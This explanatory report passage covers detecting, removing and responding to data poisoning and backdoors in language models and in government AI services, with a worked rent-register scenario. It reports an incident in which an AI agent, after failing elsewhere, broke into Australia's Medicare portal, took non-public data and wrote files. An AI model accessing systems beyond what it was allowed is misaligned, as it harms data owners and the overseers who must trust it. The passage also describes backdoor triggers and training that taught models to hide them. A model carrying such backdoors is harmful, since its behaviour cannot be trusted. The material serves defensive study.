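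Testing phrases similar to a trigger may also fail to reveal a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this with their language-switching backdoor, the model almost always behaved normally. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers in several kinds of backdoored model. A tester might therefore find some backdoors by accident, but finding none doesn't show that a model is clean.

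### Searching a model for a backdoor

Better searches examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner for models whose parameters anyone can download. Backdoored models tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or retrain the model.

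*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most, but not all, of six other models, whose backdoors produced insecure code that varied from case to case.

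Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be

0.8^13 ≈ 5.5%

Staff at a site that hosts 100,000 clean models would have to investigate 100 of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 20,000 at a rate of 20%.

A scanner that relies on memorised examples can also miss a backdoor that left few of them in the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak signs of them. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a fixed phrase, and others that need several triggers together.

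Haselhorst and colleagues' own method requires a second model that the tester believes to be clean. They train this model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity differs most.

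One test model had a backdoor that made it answer obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The difference between the two models was about 40 standard deviations above its usual level on the trigger prompts, and about three above it on prompts that merely resembled the trigger. A tester who didn't know about the backdoor could use such partial matches to search for it.

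To measure this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, while a random order would have scored about 0.02 or less. But the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include some. A tester whose collection lacks such groups might find nothing. The method also gives a top ten for a clean model, so somebody has to decide whether the highest-ranked prompts reveal anything wrong.

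A third approach compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's parameters with the changes in models known to be clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) reports that this caught every backdoor in the study. At first, it also flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had used smaller training steps than the developers of the original clean examples. After a correction for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The models were small, and for one of the three model families the alarm threshold depended on a single clean model. A false-alarm rate measured on one developer's models may be wrong for another's.

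Developers can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple detector used a model's internal activity to tell when a backdoor was about to act. Given one triggered case and one ordinary case, the detector scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. However, researchers had built those models for the purpose, and a real attacker's backdoor may leave different signs.

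For an agent that runs commands, Hu and colleagues recommend checking the command itself. The company can confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer, give it only the permissions it needs and have a person approve risky steps. These precautions work whatever the trigger is, but they slow the work and interrupt it more often. They would not help a resident who receives a false savings limit, because an AI service can give a wrong answer without running an unusual command.

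Backdoor scanners cannot detect a false fact or a preference that a model has learned if it needs no trigger, so the developer has to check the model's answers against a reliable source, as researchers did when they checked medical advice against a knowledge graph.

### Removing what a model has learned

After finding a backdoor, the developer can try to remove it from the existing model, but ordinary safety training does not do this reliably. Haselhorst and colleagues cite research in which training against known bad behaviour taught a model to hide its trigger better, so a model could pass the developer's tests and still be dangerous.

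Continued training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, but it is hard to know how much is enough. Souly and colleagues planted the same language-switching backdoor in three ways, all of which worked almost perfectly at first. During clean training, one version weakened faster than another, yet was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. A developer who stops clean training when one backdoor seems weak therefore cannot assume that another has faded as much.

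More specialised training has worked better. In a method called targeted latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's internal activity in ways that encourage bad behaviour, and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively, even when the developers did not know the trigger, but that the result does not prove a model is clean.

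Developers could also switch off the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose backdoors made them continue English text in French or German. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change. A developer who switched off only the features that identify triggered prompts might therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also used the trigger to find the relevant features, and a developer dealing with an unknown backdoor would not know the trigger.

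### Training again from the start

Full retraining removes the effects of poisoned documents only if the developer removes those documents first. When Souly and colleagues repeated their training runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor every time, so a company that retrained on the same data would probably get the same backdoor.

A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in training is

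6 × parameters × tokens

Training Souly and colleagues' largest model takes about 6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens, or 2 × 10²² calculations. If a processor completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs 2 dollars an hour, retraining would take about 14,000 processor-hours and cost about 28,000 dollars. A model with 100 times as many parameters would also need 100 times as much text, so retraining it would cost 10,000 times as much, or about 280 million dollars. Post-training and testing would add to both figures.

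Restarting from a saved copy of the model would reduce the retraining needed if the poison arrived late, for instance in a fine-tuning dataset. It saves little when poisoned documents are scattered through the pretraining data. With 250 documents in random positions, the first would appear on average after 0.4% of training, so nearly every saved copy would already have been trained on some of them.

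Besides its guarantee, voting makes it easier to remove the effect of a false record. If 50 models have trained on separate parts of the data and the developer traces a false record to one part, only the model trained on that part needs retraining, because the other 49 never learned from the record.

### When the false page was only retrieved

When a false answer comes only from a page the service retrieved, correcting or deleting that page may be enough to fix it, as long as the service also deletes its stored copies and no other page repeats the claim.

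A service can also limit the influence of a false page that nobody has found yet. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 defence in which the model answers from each retrieved page separately, and the service then combines the results. One version collects the words that appear most often in the answers and has the model write a final answer from them. Another combines the probabilities that the model gives each next word, and uses a word only if it is clearly more probable than any other.

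When a model reads five pages together, a single persuasive page can influence the whole reply. If the model instead writes a separate answer from each page, one false page can affect only one answer. This requires more computing, and the model may miss a conclusion that depends on facts from two pages.

This protection fails if most of the retrieved pages are false, as can happen when a propaganda network publishes many pages on a subject that reliable publishers have neglected. The city's chatbot retrieved only two pages about the housing allowance, one with the correct limit and the other with the false limit. Separate answers from the two pages would have tied, and the chatbot could then have sent the woman with 8,000 pounds in savings to an adviser.

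## How governments respond when they cannot be sure of their data

Officials often have to act before anyone has established whether their data is poisoned. Hershkovitz argues that this doubt is itself harmful. Leaders who only suspect poisoning may slow their decisions, overrule automated systems or abandon AI tools. In a military contest, any of these responses gives the other side the initiative, so an attacker could benefit from just a rumour of poisoning.

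Hershkovitz also warns that officials can make the opposite mistake and treat a model's output as authoritative when it is only probable. A poisoned model does the most harm in an organisation that makes this mistake, because nobody there questions its answers.

The claim about suspicion is based on an essay about AI in warfare, a US Department of Homeland Security study and an article about military alliances. Hershkovitz lists subjects that still need research, including how organisations respond to suspected poisoning.

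### Too much doubt or too little

Studies of officials have had mixed results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They tested for automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite warning signs from other sources. They found none in any experiment, because participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's.

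The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly on the advice of a discriminatory algorithm. Participants in the previous experiment had been more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. The civil servants were not, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, bad publicity about an algorithm can make officials more careful without making them reject its advice. But the experiment didn't test civil servants before the scandal, so it can't show whether they had come to rely on algorithms less.

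A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was closer to data poisoning. Staff there use a model's risk scores to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, and the fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

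Overruling the model was often right in those cases, whereas Hershkovitz counts it among the harms of suspicion. The staff could also use what the caller had told them. If somebody had falsified the family's records, those records might have misled both the model and the staff.

Abandoning a poisoned model can cause more errors than keeping it. Suppose a model deciding 1 million claims normally gets 2% wrong, poisoning raises this to 2.2%, and staff working without the model would get 4% wrong. The poisoned model would make 22,000 errors and the staff would make 40,000. But if the 2,000 errors added by poisoning all affect disabled people in one town, that is a serious injustice, and the agency has good reason to stop using the model for that group while keeping it for everyone else.

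Neither study told officials that someone might have poisoned their data, so Hershkovitz's prediction about suspicion remains untested.

### The intrusion into Medicare's statistics

In 2026, an AI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public database run by the Australian government that publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

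The table shows how news of the breach passed from OpenAI to the public. The dates are in Australian time and come mainly from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
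| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

This was a breach of access, and nobody has suggested that the agent was trying to poison data, but it did write to the server. OpenAI said in an email that the model had created a small test file and read it back, and that a review had found no evidence that it deleted data or saw patients' records. Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining at the time, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

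Neither account says that the agent changed any health statistics. OpenAI's statement about deleted data does not rule out changed figures, and only a comparison with an earlier copy could show whether there were any. If the agent had changed a figure on 19 June, a developer who copied the statistics on the first of each month would have copied the false figure three times before the agency confirmed the vulnerability.

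The political complaints were largely about the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The opposition's deputy leader, Jane Hume, found it alarming that the government had learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it (SBS News, *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published four days after the announcement, OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

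The prime minister's department then reviewed the government's own conduct. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed for almost 36 hours. The review also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for new kinds of incident such as this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider the wider consequences early enough.

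Poisoning would be even harder for such procedures to handle. OpenAI could search its records of the agent's work and report what it found, but an anonymous attacker has no reason to report what they did. The security team may not hear of a false record, because nobody has broken in.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. One is to consider requiring AI developers to report safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no such duty. Legislation on AI safety may follow in 2027.

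### Binding rules and official advice

The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, explicitly mentions data poisoning. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article sets no limit on the amount of poisoned data and prescribes no particular test, so developers have considerable freedom in how they comply.

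The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The EU has moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A chatbot that explains benefit rules without deciding claims may fall outside the high-risk category, although a wrong answer can stop somebody from applying.

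China's rules on poisoning cover particular services. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures requiring providers of AI services that imitate human companions to guard their training data against poisoning and tampering. The final measures followed in 2026. They bind these providers, so they would not apply to a model that only assesses benefit claims. The regulator's four-month campaign against AI misuse also covered training data but created no permanent duty.

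The US National Security Agency (2025) and its partners published guidance on AI data security that recommends provenance records, encryption, secure storage and digital signatures. Digital signatures let a recipient check who issued a file and whether it has changed since. The guidance distinguishes poisoning from data drift, a gradual change in data that can happen without an attacker. An agency that confuses the two may accuse an innocent contributor or dismiss an attack as ordinary change. The guidance is not legally binding, but a government could make parts of it compulsory by writing them into its contracts.

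NIST's 2025 classification of attacks is also voluntary, but its definitions could affect what a supplier has to do. If a supplier agrees to protect against "data poisoning" in NIST's narrower sense, it may have no duty to protect the pages that a chatbot looks up. Article 15 likewise uses the term for manipulation of training data, though it separately covers inputs designed to make a model fail. A public body that wants protection for both the training data and the pages a chatbot looks up should ask for both by name.

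### An agency suspects its rent data

Suppose an agency that pays housing support uses a model to reject claims with inflated rents. The model learns what rents are normal from a public register where landlords file what they charge, and the agency retrains it on the first of every month. On 5 October, a tenants' group reports that somebody has been filing hundreds of false, very low rents in one district since mid-July. If the group is right, the model now treats ordinary rents there as inflated.

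The agency has to decide whether to stop the model before it knows. Comparing the expected loss with the cost of stopping gives a simple rule:

stop if probability of poisoning × daily loss if poisoned > daily cost of stopping

Suppose the agency handles 1,000 claims a day, 40 of them from the district, and that deciding a claim by hand costs 15 dollars more. If the report is true, the model wrongly rejects four of the district's claims each day, costing tenants 1,500 dollars each, or 6,000 dollars in total. Moving only the district's claims to staff costs 600 dollars a day, which is worthwhile if the probability of poisoning is above 10%. Moving every claim to staff costs 15,000 dollars a day, which is not worthwhile even if the report is certainly true, unless other districts are affected too.

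Limiting the service in this way also makes a hoax less damaging. A fake report of poisoning costs the agency 600 dollars a day instead of 15,000 until staff disprove it. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. The agency could decide in advance which parts of the service staff can take over and how quickly.

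Someone must have the authority to give the order. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025) names a general manager as the agency's accountable official for AI, with oversight of high-risk uses. In the rent case, such an official would also need to hear about the tenants' report quickly, and checking a public inbox once a day would not ensure that.

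Before anyone corrects the register, the agency should save it as it stands, along with its earlier copies, the three models trained since July and the logs of their decisions. It should record a checksum for each file so that it can later show nobody has altered the evidence. If staff deleted the false rents first, investigators could lose the account names and filing dates that connect them. The agency can save the evidence the same day, so this need not delay protection for claimants.

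Next, the agency has to find the tenants who lost money. Between 1 August and 5 October, the model decided about 2,600 claims from the district. The agency can run them all through its July model, which it trained before the false filings began. Suppose the July model decides 300 of them differently. At 10 dollars a claim, staff can recheck those for 3,000 dollars, instead of 26,000 for all 2,600. They still have to look at each of the 300, because some rents will really have risen since July.

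The July model may also miss some wrong decisions, so staff should recheck a random sample of the other 2,300. If they find no errors in 100 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean around 70 more wrong decisions. Deciding whether to recheck the rest is partly a question of fairness, because the tenants bear the loss.

Governments can identify the people affected by an ordinary data theft more easily than those harmed by poisoned data. When a medical centre suffered a breach, Services Australia (2024) arranged to compare the centre's data with its own Medicare and welfare records so that it could identify affected customers and protect their accounts. It could do this because the centre's data showed whose numbers had leaked. A poisoned rent figure isn't tied to any particular tenant, so the agency has to work out whom it harmed.

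The letter to each tenant should say that false rent data may have caused the rejection, that the agency is rechecking the claim, and when it will reply. The tenant should not have to prove that the register was wrong. The reviewing official should read the tenancy agreement, which is better evidence of the rent, before seeing the model's result. Anyone whose claim succeeds should receive the missed payments, even if the normal appeal deadline has passed. The agency should also publish a notice, because people who heard about the rejections and never applied do not appear in its records.

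To restore the service, the agency needs data from before the attack. FedTech's *Data Poisoning Threatens AI's Promise in Government* (2025) recommends backups that nobody can modify, so an agency that suspects its October dataset can go back to September's. But the rent model's August and September backups are also poisoned. The latest backup from before the known false filings is from 1 July, and it is safe only if the attacker did not start earlier than the tenants' group believes.

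A long delay in discovering a breach can leave an agency with no clean copy of its data. If Services Australia had kept only the last three monthly copies of its Medicare statistics, then by the time it confirmed the vulnerability, all three would have dated from after the June breach. Unmodifiable backups would not have helped, because they would have preserved any false records too. Agencies therefore need some much older copies, perhaps one from each year.

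Many public bodies are not well prepared for this. In a 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office, 82% of the government bodies in one set of figures said they had an incident response plan, but only 71% rated themselves at the second level of maturity for regular backups. The auditors examined Services Australia directly and found it was not well placed to keep working or recover after a major incident, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

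The agency in the example can add newer rents to the July copy after checking them against tenancy agreements. It should then test the retrained model on the claims it wrongly rejected, and have staff decide the district's claims alongside the model for several weeks. If staff and the model disagree no more often in that district than elsewhere, the agency can let the model decide again.

### When to tell people

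An agency that suspects its data has been poisoned might prefer to stay silent until it is certain. A warning can lower trust even if the data turns out to be sound, as the British experiment on AI in government suggests. A warning might also reveal to the attacker which filings the agency has found. If only one suspicion in five is correct, announcing every suspicion will raise four false alarms for each real case, and people may stop listening.

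But silence harms people who could otherwise protect themselves. In the rent example, four more tenants lose support each day the model stays in use. Banks, charities and other agencies that use the same register can't check their own systems until somebody warns them.

Disclosing a problem first may also help the organisation. In a 2005 experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, *Stealing Thunder*, people found an organisation more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when others did. Those who found it more credible also considered the crisis less serious. The experiment did not involve a government or poisoned data, so the effect on an agency could be weaker.

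There is less evidence from real incidents. The survey after the Düsseldorf hospital attack only weakly supports telling people more. In 2017, after a different Medicare breach, a former police detective told an Australian Senate inquiry that the government's response meant fewer people would trust it with their health details. This was an expert's opinion, not a measurement, and it comes from a report reposted by Dissent (2017). In the 2026 case, both the government and the opposition criticized the delay, but nobody has published a study of its effect on Australians' trust.

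The agency can avoid much of the alarm by telling different people at different times. It should warn the register's operator and other known users as soon as the suspicion is credible, because they can check their data without a public announcement. It should tell tenants when staff find that their claims may be affected. A public statement becomes urgent when the agency cannot list everyone at risk, or when it has already changed the service noticeably.

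The agency may also have to speak earlier than it planned. The released messages about Medicare show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A tenants' group that has found hundreds of false rents could go to a newspaper at any time. On the first day, the agency could say that it is investigating rents in one district, that staff are now deciding claims there and that payments already approved will continue. It could also give the date of its next update, without guessing how many tenants the false data has harmed.
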